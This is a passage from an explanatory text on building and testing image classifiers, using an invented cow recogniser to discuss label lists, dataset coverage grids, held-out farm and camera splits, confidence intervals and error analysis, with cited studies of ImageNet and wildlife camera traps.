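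A network trained on this list can't answer "cow" for any picture, wherever the cow is standing. The best it can do is "ox", which strictly means a castrated male kept for work. The list also has "alp" and "seashore", so a network that labels a cow on a beach "seashore" has given a defensible answer. Anyone who tests such a network on beach cows should decide beforehand whether "ox" counts as right and "seashore" as wrong. Otherwise they may blame a shortcut for what is really a missing word. (This doesn't excuse Clarifai's tagger, which had the label "cow" and used it for the cow in the pasture.)

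Some of ImageNet's other faults come from the way people checked its labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains that ImageNet's makers searched the web for the name of each class and showed the results to paid online workers, who ticked every picture that contained the named thing. The workers didn't choose between labels or know what the other labels were. When Tsipras's team had people label 10,000 of the pictures more carefully, 2,156 turned out to contain objects from at least two classes. In nearly a third of those, the ImageNet label did not name what people considered the main object.

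Labellers for the cow recogniser should see the whole list of labels, because someone who is asked only whether a picture contains a cow may well say yes to a buffalo. Having to choose between "cow", "buffalo" and "neither" will make them look at the horns.

Luccioni and Rolnick (2023), in *Bugs in the Data*, asked 20 specialists to audit ImageNet-1k's 269 classes of wild animals and 13,450 pictures from those classes. The specialists judged 11.5% of the classes to be unclear and found that 11.9% overlapped with another class. For example, "meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate classes, although a meerkat is a mongoose. They also found that 12.3% of the pictures had the wrong label. The error rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in a few classes almost every label was wrong. Another 1.4% of the pictures showed stuffed toys and other imitation animals, the same problem as with the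 plastic cow.

The choice of classes also favours the United States and Europe. Of the 25 bird classes that name a single species, 60% name one that lives in the United States, which has 8.4% of the world's bird species. For Europe the figures are 48% and 5.0%. The audit left out domestic breeds, so it doesn't show how good the "ox" pictures are. But cattle breeds also vary by region, and a collection drawn from the same kind of web search could easily favour the same regions.

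### Planning the collection as a grid

Once they have settled the labels, the makers can plan the collection as a grid. Every picture has a breed, a setting, a season, a camera and a viewpoint. Putting two of these along the sides of a table and counting the pictures in each cell shows what is missing. The 5,000 cow pictures in the invented training set might look like this:

| Setting (invented counts) | Holstein | Jersey | Other breeds | Total |
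|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 3,900 | 700 | 150 | 4,750 |
| Barn | 140 | 20 | 0 | 160 |
| Milking parlour | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Yard or road | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Snow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 18 cells are empty. Nobody has photographed a cow in snow or on a beach, so those rows need new sites. The parlour row has a subtler fault. If breed and setting were unrelated, each cell would hold roughly

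row total × column total / total number of pictures

If breed and setting were independent, we would expect 60 × 730 / 5,000, or about 9, pictures of Jerseys in the parlour, but there are none. Perhaps every parlour picture came from one farm with a Holstein herd. One visit to a Jersey farm at milking time would supply the missing pictures.

The makers also need the same table for sheep, horses and dogs. If they fill the barn row with only cows, the classifier will learn to associate barns with cows, as well as grass with cows. They should also photograph the farm dog in the barn, and the empty barn.

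Tidying a collection can make it less varied. In *UAV-Based Computer Vision for Cattle Detection and Feed Bunk Spatial Analysis* (2026), researchers filmed a corral by drone and discarded the pictures of areas without cattle and those from the start of each flight, when the drone's height varied. This was reasonable for a study of how cattle line up to eat, but those pictures would have given a general cow recogniser useful examples of bare ground and of cows at other sizes.

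Cameras usually record the date, and a photographer can note the farm, but somebody has to look at the pictures to find out the setting and viewpoint. The makers can find large gaps by checking only a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen cow pictures include none in snow, they can be about 95% sure that snow appears in less than 1% of the collection, because if it appeared in 1%, a sample that size would include no snow only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

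Collecting pictures of every combination soon becomes impossible. Ten breeds, eight settings, four seasons, five cameras and four viewpoints make 6,400 combinations. A more modest aim is to cover every pair of values, such as Jersey with snow or barn with night camera. There are 370 pairs, and each picture covers ten of them, so 2,000 well-planned pictures could cover each pair about 54 times on average. Most of the full combinations, such as a Jersey in snow photographed from behind with a night camera, would still have no pictures.

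### What existing cattle pictures cover

The makers may be able to fill some of the cells with pictures from existing datasets. *Public Computer Vision Datasets for Precision Livestock Farming* (2024) surveys 58 public livestock datasets, 27 of them of cattle. Researchers build each dataset for a particular job, which determines the cells it can fill. *BoviShift* (Shagor, Tonmoy and Miah, 2026) estimates weight, age and breed from the listings of a Bangladeshi cattle marketplace. *CattleEyeView* (Ong, Retta and colleagues, 2023) counts cattle as they walk along a loading ramp. *Beyond Humans* (2026) tests face recognition on several species, using a small public set for cattle.

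| Source | Cattle | Place and time | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shagor and colleagues | 2,657, nearly all bulls; 80% have the breed "LOCAL" | one marketplace, 2021 to 2026 | stills against a prepared backdrop, and walk-around videos |
| Ong and colleagues | 753, from six beef breeds | one farm's ramp, November 2021 to March 2022 | from 3.7 metres overhead |
| *UAV-Based Computer Vision for Cattle Detection and Feed Bunk Spatial Analysis* | 110, all Nelore | one corral in Brazil, July to October 2024 | from a drone |
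| *Beyond Humans* | 46, mainly Holstein and Jersey | one Australian farm, plus YouTube | faces |

The marketplace stills, the ramp pictures and the corral pictures each show essentially one setting. Pooling them would add breeds and viewpoints but also create new shortcuts. Every Nelore would be in a corral seen from a drone and every Angus on a ramp seen from above, so a network trained to name breeds could do well by recognising the ground.

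The marketplace set contains no cows in the farmer's sense of the word, since 2,646 of its 2,657 animals are intact bulls and the other 11 are steers and heifers. Shagor and colleagues warn against extending their results to dairy cattle. Four of their nine breed categories have six animals or fewer, too few for a network to learn much about those breeds.

A collection can contain many pictures and still cover little variety. Shagor and colleagues have 10,610 stills, but almost every animal appears in four of them. Ong and colleagues have 30,703 frames from 14 videos. *Beyond Humans* made three versions of each face picture by rotating it up to 5 degrees and changing its brightness by up to 25%. Such copies may help in training, but they don't add to the variety the collection covers.

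Collections often cover few seasons, too. *AI in Agriculture* (2025) describes MmCows, a dairy collection gathered in two weeks. Many collections also aren't publicly available. *ReCowGnition* (2026) found that researchers had tested earlier cow-face systems on small private sets from the same farm as the training pictures.

Dropping incomplete records can skew a dataset. In the 2024 part of the marketplace set, 40% of the animals have no usable weight, and these animals are larger on average than the rest. Keeping only the complete records would unintentionally remove a disproportionate share of the large cattle.

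In *Advanced Machine Learning and Deep Learning Techniques for Enhanced Cattle Identification*, Chowdhury, Galib and colleagues (2026) report that detection performance drops by 20% to 30% when models trained on Holsteins are applied to Angus or indigenous breeds. The figure comes from a review's summary of other people's work, and a change of breed usually brings a change of farm and camera, so I would treat it as a reason to fill in the breed column rather than as a measure of the effect of breed alone.

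### Where to spend 2,000 pictures

Suppose the makers of the invented recogniser can afford 2,000 further pictures of cows. To keep the prior odds even, they also add 2,000 pictures without cows, in the old proportions of 200 on grass and 1,800 off it. In Bayes' rule, the evidence from missing grass is

share of cow pictures off grass / share of other pictures off grass

and the second share stays at 0.90. As before, the animal's shape favours "cow" by 10 to 1.

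| New cow pictures (invented) | Cow pictures off grass | Evidence from missing grass | Confidence, cow off grass | Confidence, cow on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 250 of 5,000 | 0.056 | 36% | 99.0% |
| All 2,000 on grass | 250 of 7,000 | 0.040 | 28% | 99.0% |
| Half on, half off | 1,250 of 7,000 | 0.198 | 66% | 98.8% |
| All 2,000 off grass | 2,250 of 7,000 | 0.357 | 78% | 98.5% |

Taking all 2,000 new pictures away from grass more than doubles the recogniser's confidence where it was failing and lowers it by half a percentage point where it was doing well. The first off-grass pictures help most, and about 380 of the 2,000 would be enough to raise confidence to 50% where the recogniser was failing.

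In the second row, the 2,000 extra pictures make the recogniser worse because of the balancing. The makers added 1,800 off-grass pictures without cows and none with cows. If they had added only the cows on grass, the off-grass counts would not have changed, and the recogniser's confidence on off-grass pictures would have stayed at 36%.

The recogniser can also report cows that aren't there. For a sheep in a meadow, the shape might count 10 to 1 against "cow" while the grass counts 9.5 to 1 in favour, so the original recogniser gives "cow" a probability of 49%. Adding the 2,000 pictures of cows off grass lowers this to 40%. If the makers instead spent the money on 2,000 pictures of meadows without cows, and weighted the pictures to keep the odds even, it would fall to 21%, but a cow off grass would get only 44%. The better purchase depends on whether missing a cow or reporting one that isn't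 there is worse for the farmer.

If all the new pictures came from one barn, the table would look just as good, but the beach row of the grid would still have no pictures.

### More pictures or more variety

The calculation is set up in a way that favours variety, so it needs checking against experiments. *How many images do I need?* (2020) found that, in three geographically diverse collections of wildlife pictures, accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of training pictures. On such a curve, going from 100 to 1,000 pictures raises accuracy as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

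Adding more training pictures from the same places can soon stop helping much at new places. Beery and colleagues trained classifiers on a quarter, half and all of the pictures from ten camera locations, each cropped to the animal, and tested them at other locations. Accuracy was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%, so going from half the pictures to all of them added only 0.4 percentage points.

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of variety separately from the number of pictures. They arranged pictures in a grid of object and viewpoint, for example five car models by five ranges of angle, and kept some cells out of training. They then trained on pictures from more and more of the remaining cells while holding the total number constant, so that each cell supplied fewer. Accuracy on the unseen combinations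 improved substantially, but accuracy on the familiar ones fell somewhat, as it did on grass in the invented example.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, ran the opposite test as well. Their pictures had two properties for a network to name, such as a digit and its colour. When they used up to four times as many pictures of the same few combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. When they filled more of the grid instead, results improved in stages:

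| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | about chance |
| 25% to 75% | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | above 90% on most of the collections |

These figures are optimistic, because the team picked the version of each network that did best on the test pictures. They are also discouraging for anyone working with a real grid, since filling three quarters of 6,400 cells would take at least 4,800 carefully chosen pictures.

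Uselis and colleagues do prove that far fewer would suffice under one condition. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, or vector, before it chooses a label. Suppose that the vector for a cow on a beach is simply a cow part plus a beach part. Then the network can work out a combination it has never seen:

cow on beach = cow on grass + sheep on beach − sheep on grass

If a network represents every combination as the sum of its parts in this way, and the parts are sufficiently independent, seeing each value in two combinations is enough for it to get all the other combinations right. Pictures of sheep on beaches would then help it recognise cows on beaches. However, networks trained from scratch came close to this arrangement only after seeing most of the possible combinations. Large pretrained models had it in part.

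Beery and colleagues also varied the number of training locations from one to ten and found that using more than two hardly changed accuracy at new locations. They expected many more than ten to improve it, but didn't test this.

This need not contradict the grid experiments, because the two tasks differ. Madan's team tested a familiar car from a familiar angle, and only the pairing was new. A new camera location is an entire row of the grid missing from training, because the network was given no pictures of any animal there. Ten locations in the American Southwest may also be too alike for a network to learn which features of a place to ignore.

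Classifiers trained on large collections can still do much worse on pictures from new places. *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* reports over 95% accuracy at familiar locations for species with at least 1,000 training pictures, but about 70% at new ones. It attributes another team's smaller drop to that team's millions of training pictures. That could be right, but larger collections also tend to come from more places, so the variety may explain the smaller drop instead. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* used 3 million pictures from 18 studies in ten American states. Its species model was 96.8% accurate on pictures from those studies, but between 36% and 91% accurate on collections from outside them.

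All these location results concern wild animals, so they don't show how many farms a cow recogniser needs. They do suggest that going from two farms to ten might help less than hoped, and that adding another thousand pictures from the same farm probably won't help much.

### Making pictures instead of taking them

Pictures of cows on beaches are rare, but they can be made. The simplest way is to cut cows out of meadow pictures and paste them onto other backgrounds. When Xiao's team trained networks on cut-and-paste pictures, the networks got better at recognizing objects on random backgrounds, but the test pictures were cut and pasted too. The gain may be smaller on real photographs, where a cow on sand casts a shadow and has wet legs.

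Madan's team filled its grid of cars with computer-rendered pictures, which gave it complete control over angle, lighting and background, but it also tested the networks on rendered cars. For livestock, the 2024 survey of public datasets suggests supplementing photographs with generated images but doesn't test the idea.

Generated pictures may not be able to fully replace photographs, because an image generator also learns from pictures and may have seen few cows in milking parlours. It might draw the parlour wrongly, or draw the same one every time. If the only generated pictures are of cows in parlours, the invented recogniser could learn to use those mistakes as a shortcut for identifying cows. Its makers could reduce that risk by generating pictures of sheep, dogs and empty parlours with the same generator. They should still test the recogniser on photographs, because they can't find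 the generator's mistakes by testing on its own pictures.

### Variations nobody lists

A grid only has columns for the variations that somebody thought of. Dietterich's students probably wouldn't have included a column for bubbles in alcohol. Luccioni and Rolnick found a wombat in a dress, with butterfly wings and human hands, among ImageNet's wild animals. Uselis and colleagues point out that even when people can name the variations, most combinations will stay rare however large a collection grows, because each new property multiplies the number of cells.

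The grid also goes out of date. In the Bangladeshi marketplace, Sahiwals made up 14.0% of the cattle in 2023, 1.5% in 2025 and 13.5% in 2026. A maker who planned the breed column from the 2025 listings would have included almost no Sahiwals, a year before their share rose again.

Adding columns for the farm and the date to the grid partly solves this, even if nobody knows what differs between them. Each new farm has its own mud, fences, lamps and ear tags, so the makers get pictures of all these without having to list them. For a total of 2,000 pictures, 20 from each of 100 farms would probably be better than 1,000 from each of two, although collecting them would take more travel.

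## Testing on places and animals absent from training

To find out how well the hypothetical recogniser works on new farms, its makers must test it on farms that supplied no training pictures. The usual random split doesn't measure this, because it puts pictures from every farm in both the training set and the test set.

### Near-copies in the test set

Cameras on farms and in the wild often take pictures in bursts. Suppose a barn camera takes five pictures of a cow as she walks past, and a program sends each picture at random to training (nine times in ten) or to the test (one time in ten). The chance that a test picture has at least one of its four companions in training is

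1 − 0.1^4 = 0.9999

When pictures from the same burst are split between the training and test sets, nearly every test picture has a labelled near-copy in the training set, and the classifier can get it right by matching the mud, the light and the gate. Keeping each burst in one set removes the near-copies, but the test pictures would still show the same gate, through the same lens, as the training pictures from the day before.

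The cow-face benchmark *ReCowGnition* shows how much near-copies can add to a score. Programs had to identify which of 161 cows on a German dairy farm a picture showed by finding the most similar picture in a labelled album. The best program, which was trained on cows from other farms, got 96.4% right when the album included pictures from the same recording session and 30.3% when it did not. CLIP, with no special training on cows, fell from 69.2% to 2.3%, so nearly all its apparent skill came from matching pictures taken in the same session. Near-copies in the album inflate a classifier's score in much the same way as near-copies in a training set.

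Some well-known wildlife results also come from random splits. For example, *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* reports 96.8% accuracy on a random tenth of its collection.

### Choosing what to hold out

To test a classifier on farms absent from its training, its makers can keep all the pictures from each farm in the same set. With 100 farms, they might train on 70, use 10 to decide such things as when to stop training, and keep 20 for the final test. With only five, they can hold out each farm in turn, train a new classifier on the other four, and report all five results.

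Farms aren't the only possible unit. *Recent Advances in Vision-Based Beef Cattle Body Measurement Technologies*, a review article, advises against relying on random splits and recommends separating animals, farms, dates, breeds and sensors. Each separation answers a different question:

| Kept out of training | What the test estimates | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | accuracy for the next customer | often the breed and the region |
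| Camera | accuracy when a known farm adds a camera | the cows and the buildings |
| Date | accuracy next season on the same farm | the cows, the buildings and the camera |
| Breed | accuracy on cattle that look different | little, since a new breed usually comes with a new farm |

The date split, which tests the recogniser on images from dates absent from training, is enough for a farmer who will only ever use one camera on one herd. A company that wants to sell the recogniser needs the farm split, which tests it on farms absent from training and usually gives worse results.

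Testing on a separate recording session can still leave the same animals in both the training and test sets. *Real-Time Localisation of Dorsal Anatomical Regions on Dairy Cows* (2026) describes software that locates points on a cow's back. Its developers trained it on three afternoon milking sessions and tested it on a morning one, but 27 of the 138 test frames showed cows that also appeared in the afternoon. The software scored 0.760 on the other 111 frames and 0.752 on the whole test, so familiar cows had not inflated the result. This check takes little work if somebody has recorded which cow is in each picture. In *Deep Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Infrared-Thermography-Based CMT-Status Classification*, a study of udder health, the researchers tried to keep each cow's pictures together, but they could not confirm that they had succeeded because they had no logbook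 linking pictures to animals.

### Ten known cameras and ten new ones

The paper that opened with the three cow photographs went on to a proper experiment on this question. Beery and colleagues chose 20 wildlife cameras at random in the American Southwest, close enough together for the plants and animals to be much the same. The cameras had taken 57,868 pictures, each labelled as empty or as one of 15 kinds of animal. The researchers divided them like this:

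| Cameras | Days | Use | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 known | even | training | 13,553 |
| 10 known | even | deciding when to stop training | 3,484 |
| 10 known | odd | test | 15,827 |
| 1 new | all | deciding when to stop training | 1,725 |
| 9 new | all | test | 23,275 |

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" alternated training and test days at the known cameras because a single cut-off date would have mixed changes of season with the change of place. This made the test at those cameras rather easy, since most test pictures were taken the day after training pictures from the same camera. The paper also saved two versions of each network. One did best on validation pictures from known cameras, and the other, used for the tests at new locations, did best on validation pictures from a new camera.

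The researchers used Inception v3, a network already trained on ImageNet. They trained it further, once on whole pictures and once on pictures cropped to the animal, leaving out pictures with no animal. They also scored whole bursts, counting a burst as right if the most confident label in it was right.

| Test | Error at known locations | Error at new locations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% |
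| Cropped animals | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |
| Whole pictures, by burst | 17.7% | 34.53% | 95% |
| Cropped animals, by burst | 7.06% | 15.77% | 123% |

The error rate on single pictures, whole or cropped, more than doubled at places absent from training. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably doesn't explain the rise. Adding "empty" as a sixteenth label hardly changed the error rates on whole pictures, which were then 20.83% at familiar places and 41.08% at new ones.

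Cropping more than halved the error both at locations seen in training and at new ones. The gap between them shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the relative increase in error at new locations grew from 115% to 140%, so whether cropping helped the network cope with new places depends on the measure. Scenery was probably not the whole problem, because a crop removes most of it but leaves the effects of the lens, the flash and the viewing angle. People drew the boxes for the crops, so these figures omit the mistakes a program would make in finding the animal.

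Beery and colleagues also estimated how many more training pictures would make up for the accuracy lost at new locations. They plotted the error for each kind of animal against its number of training pictures and fitted a line. At known locations, the line reached an error of 5.33% on crops and 18% on whole pictures with 500 training pictures. At new locations, it reached the same errors with 10,000, which is 20 times as many.

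That figure is rough. It uses a different measure of error from the table, and the fitted lines explain only about a quarter of the variation. The lines also compare common animals with rare ones rather than following one animal as its pictures accumulate. Doubling the pictures from these ten cameras had barely helped at new locations, so the figure doesn't show that taking 20 times as many with the same cameras would help.

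Detectors, which draw a box around each animal, lost less accuracy at new locations than classifiers did. On a score out of 100 that rewards finding animals and penalises false boxes, one detector got 77.1 at known locations and 70.2 at new ones, an increase in error of about 30%. When scored on bursts of photos instead of single photos, it got 84.8 and 84.1. Finding an animal seems to carry over to new places better than naming it does. But if a detector were set to find 95% of the animals, only 1% of its boxes would be correct.

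### The same test eight years later

WILDS, a set of benchmarks from 2021, made this kind of experiment a standard test. Its wildlife dataset, iWildCam, uses different locations for training and testing (*Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, 2025). In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of training one version of CLIP on iWildCam. They scored each by macro F1, which averages the scores for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

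The paper's own method scored 49.6 at known locations and 38.1 at new ones, the best of the eight methods at new locations. Ordinary training scored 47.2 and 35.6. Every method scored between 8 and 13 points lower at new locations than at known ones. Before any training on wildlife pictures, the model had scored 8.7 at known locations and 11.0 at new ones, so the new places do not seem to be harder in themselves, and the drop appeared only after training. Such low scores before training are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that some of what a classifier learns is useful only at the places where it learned it.

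*Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) is a systematic review of 201 journal articles from 2020 to 2026 on AI for camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave outdoors. Of these, 124 (62%) tested their software on something beyond the training data: 61 held out whole sites, 39 used a different collection, 15 used a later period and 9 used other cameras at the same site. Another 61 used only a random split, and 16 reported neither kind of test. The share that tested beyond the training data has shown no upward trend since 2020, and it is no higher for systems used in the field than for those that only processed archived pictures.

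The review found that the evidence conflicts. Some studies report steep losses at new locations, while others report acceptable transfer by classifiers that learned from many sites. A few of its cases show the spread, though the measures differ from row to row:

| System | Familiar pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Six networks, 36 camera locations | 95.6% | 68.7% at unseen locations |
| Vision-language model, Africa to America | 84.8% | 16.2% |
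| Classifier for 26 European classes | 97.3% | 93.6% at unseen sites |
| Global classifier retrained on 15 Australian species | F1 0.964 | F1 0.909 in unseen areas |
| Bat classifier | 99.3% | 96.7% to 98.2% with usual camera placement, 17.8% to 90.8% without |

### Why some classifiers lose so much more

Alsini's main explanation is breadth of training, since backgrounds predict the label less well when the pictures come from many places. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* supports this, because its model became more accurate on outside collections as the team added more training collections. But broad training doesn't guarantee high accuracy in any one place. The finished model, trained on all 18 studies, got only 36% of pictures from Missouri right, compared with 91% from Saskatchewan.

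*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) reports results that are even harder to explain by breadth of training. Fergus tested four systems, including a regional one trained on 52,292 pictures, using pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that were independent of the regional system's training data. The regional system named 90.1% of the animals correctly, while SpeciesNet, a global classifier trained on more than 65 million pictures, named 53.0% correctly.

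Much of this difference comes from the scoring. When SpeciesNet is unsure, it gives a broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Fergus counted these labels as wrong because they would not trigger an alert for a particular species. Another 31.7% of SpeciesNet's answers were broad but correct, so an ecologist who accepted them would count about 85% as correct. Fergus's scoring better suits a farmer who needs to know whether an animal is a cow, because the bovidae family also includes sheep.

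Software design also mattered. Two other systems had trained on the same regional pictures as the winner but scored only 55.6% and 54.7%. They find and name animals in a single step, and found no animal in about a quarter of the pictures. The winner uses a general detector to find the animal and a separate classifier to name it, and it missed the animal in only 1.6% of the pictures. This fits the earlier result that detectors lose less accuracy than classifiers at new cameras.

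A "new" place can also be anywhere from the next valley to another continent. The bat classifier did almost as well as before at new sites where the cameras stood at the usual distance and angle, but sometimes did very badly where they didn't. In another of Alsini's cases, researchers tested two existing classifiers on videos of deer and pigs from the tropical island of Guam. The one trained on similar animals in temperate forests got 78% to 84% right, while the one trained on African animals in tropical forests got 39% to 67%. Training on similar animals evidently helped more than training in a similar type of forest, so a cow classifier might be more accurate on familiar breeds in a new barn than on a new breed in a familiar one.

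Some of the biggest drops in performance are measured from inflated scores. One insect detector fell from 96.1 to 25.8 on a field test. In the text, Alsini attributes the fall to near-copies of images appearing in both the training and evaluation data. The accompanying table also lists different insects and vegetation growing into view, so the leak accounts for an unknown part of the fall. A change in how answers are scored can also widen the gap. A system used in the Chernobyl exclusion zone classified about 81% of single pictures correctly at its training cameras. At held-out cameras, it got both the species and the number of animals right in only 51% of visits, but that test used a stricter standard as well as new locations.

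The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they differ in what they held out of training and what they counted as correct. Few of them report contradictory results on the same test. But these differences leave someone choosing a classifier with little to go on, because the published scores were measured on images from other people's cameras.

In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, an opinion article in PLOS Biology, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that no test collection, however large, can contain all the variation a classifier will meet, and that most current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside narrow conditions. Their main example is the fall from 97% to 36% just described, which is the worst of four results. They don't mention the 91% from Saskatchewan. They also cite work on the posture of birds in flocks, where the models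 with the best benchmark scores did not give the most accurate results when people checked them by hand.

"Severely misleading" seems too strong for tests that hold out whole sites, since these do at least show a loss of accuracy. The two proposals are still sensible. The first is that researchers publish the test pictures and state the conditions under which a score should hold. The second is that they link to a tool that lets other people run the model on their own labelled pictures. A farmer with 200 labelled photographs from one barn could then learn more from them than from any benchmark about how well the model works there.

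### Other cameras, farms and breeds of cattle

Alsini's review excludes livestock and farm cameras, so none of its figures are about cows in barns. Separate studies of cattle do test on places or animals absent from training, but most of them test whether a model can identify individual cows rather than whether it can detect a cow in a picture.

For *Cross-Camera Cow Identification via Disentangled Representation Learning* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues photographed 60 Holsteins on a Chinese dairy farm over one month, at five points on the way to and from milking. They trained an ordinary network on four of the viewpoints and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with each viewpoint as the test.

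| Held-out viewpoint | Cows named correctly |
|---|---|
| Barn exit | 62.9% |
| Walking aisle, backward | 70.3% |
| Walking aisle, forward | 49.2% |
| Milking parlour entrance, from above | 9.9% |
| Milking parlour exit | 67.0% |

The average over the five viewpoints was 51.9%, although the network had trained on every one of these cows. The worst result came from the only viewpoint that looked straight down, where the network had to recognise cows by their backs after learning mostly from their sides, fronts and rears. The cameras there were also a different make. The average would be a poor guide to how well the network would work with a ceiling camera.

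Wang and colleagues then raised the average to 86.0% with a method that also learns from unlabelled pictures taken at the held-out viewpoint. This is useful because a farm can easily collect such pictures. But the viewpoint is no longer absent from training, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the system would work on the day somebody installs a camera.

By contrast, Yu, Burghardt and colleagues (2025), in *Holstein-Friesian re-identification using multiple cameras and self-supervision on a working farm*, report identifying 90 cows with more than 96% accuracy. They filmed for seven days with three ceiling cameras over neighbouring parts of one barn. Both results can be right, because recognising a cow's back is much easier from another ceiling camera's pictures of it than from pictures of only her side.

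Researchers often retrain a program on pictures from a second farm before testing it there. *Video-Based Detection of Dairy Cow Hoof-Slipping Behaviour* tested its method on a farm with a different floor and different recording equipment, about ten years after the first recordings. Its developers retrained the part that locates the hooves on pictures from the new farm. They acknowledge that this tests whether the method works after retraining, not whether the already trained program works on a new farm. *Beef Cattle Body Weight Estimation Based on Dual-View RGB Images* also retrained its program for a new breed, using 44 of its 68 Sanhe cattle for retraining and 14 for testing. Both are fair tests for a buyer willing to label pictures and retrain the program, but not for one who wants to use it without retraining.

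*Short-Term Longitudinal Biometric Identification of Cattle Using Planum Nasolabiale Images* identifies cattle by their muzzles. It used 48 animals, all from one university farm, and lists tests on other farms, breeds and cameras as future work.

None of these studies measures how often a program that only has to recognise a cow would miss one on an unfamiliar farm. The 9.9% figure comes from telling 60 Holsteins apart, which is much harder than telling a cow from a sheep, so it doesn't predict how the hypothetical recogniser would perform. Its makers would have to test it on farms absent from its training data.

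### Fourteen brown cows out of twenty

Suppose they do, on 620 pictures of different cows from held-out farms, and the recogniser gets 596 right. The overall figure of 96% hides a difference between two groups:

| Group (invented test) | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white cows | 582 of 600 | 97% | 95% to 98% |
| Brown cows | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 86% |

The worst-group accuracy is 70%. Real classifiers also do worse on some groups than their overall accuracy suggests. The European classifier in Alsini's review was 93.6% accurate overall at unseen sites, but it found only 67% of the squirrels, and only 45% of the animals it labelled "ibex" were ibex.

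Twenty pictures are few, so the makers should report an interval with the 70%. A simple method adds two right answers and two wrong ones to the count, which gives 16 out of 24, or p = 0.667 with n = 24, and then computes

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n] = 0.667 ± 0.189

or about 48% to 86%. If the makers tested many random samples of 20 brown cows and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Adding the four imaginary answers prevents an absurd result when a group has no errors. Without them, 20 right out of 20 would give an interval from 100% to 100%; with them, it runs from about 81% to 100%.

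The calculation assumes that each picture is a separate piece of evidence. If all 20 brown cows live on one farm, they share its lamps, its mud and its camera, and whatever made the recogniser miss one may have made it miss others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of pictures by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of pictures per farm, and ρ measures how alike the results from one farm are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With an invented ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 20 pictures give about as much information as four independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 27% to 94%. The makers can't estimate ρ from a single farm or tell whether the coat or the barn caused the errors.

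Using several pictures of one animal raises the same problem. The 14 Sanhe cattle supplied 140 pairs of test pictures, but if the program errs in the same direction on all ten pairs from an animal, the test is little more informative than one with 14 pairs. The udder-health study, which had two pictures per cow, tried a range of values for ρ. One network's lead over two other networks held up at the most cautious value, but its lead over a third did not, and the study treats that comparison as unresolved.

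With many farms or cameras, a computer can estimate the interval without anyone choosing ρ. It draws whole farms at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as in the real test, and computes the accuracy on their pictures. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Fergus did this with wildlife cameras, and with bursts of pictures where the cameras had no names. The regional system's 90.1% had an interval from 89.4% to 90.8%, about twice as wide as if all 27,678 pictures had been independent. SpeciesNet's interval, from 50.3% to 55.7%, was four to five times as wide as it would have been with independent pictures. Its successes and failures clustered more by camera, so the 27,678 pictures gave about as much information as 1,300 independent ones would have. The method fails for brown cows from one farm, because every draw returns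 the same farm and the interval has no width.

Testing many groups creates a further difficulty, because some may score badly by chance. If the recogniser is truly right 90% of the time in each of 20 groups, and the makers test 20 independent pictures from each, there is a 59% chance that at least one group will score 75% or lower. The worst group in a table therefore usually looks worse than it is, and the makers should confirm its result before they spend money on it. To estimate an accuracy near 70% to within 10 percentage points, they would need about 81 independent pictures of brown cows, preferably each from a different farm.

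## Searching for pictures the classifier gets wrong

A test on new farms covers only what the photographers happened to find there. If it never snowed during their visits, the invented recogniser's 96% score doesn't show how well it recognises a cow in snow. Its makers have to search for such failures, and the easiest place to start is with the errors they already know about.

### Reading the errors

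The invented test left 24 apparent errors, 18 on black-and-white cows and six on brown ones. One person can look at all of them in an hour, and should first check whether each one is really an error.

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) searched for the ImageNet pictures that a classifier gets wrong. They tested a vision transformer with three billion weights on 20,000 pictures for which experts had already listed every label they considered acceptable. The network gave some other label to 676 of them. A panel of five reviewed these and decided that 298, or 44%, weren't clear mistakes, because the network was right, the picture was unclear or the official label was faulty. Correcting for these cases raised the network's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. Some decisions required research. For example, the network had labelled a plain yellow car a taxi, and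 the panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and looked up its taxis before agreeing.

The panel then sorted the other 378 errors. The same scheme would work for cows:

| Kind of error | Share of the 378 | ImageNet example | Invented cow example | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | already removed | a bee-fly with the official label "bee" | a buffalo that somebody labelled "cow" | correct the label, check the written rule |
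| Near miss between two labels | 64.0% | "Great Pyrenees" for a kuvasz, another large white dog | "horse" for a brown cow seen from behind | collect more rear views of both |
| Near miss, right label not on the list | 14.3% | "hamster" for a chinchilla | "sheep" for a goat standing in front of the cow | decide whether goats need a label |
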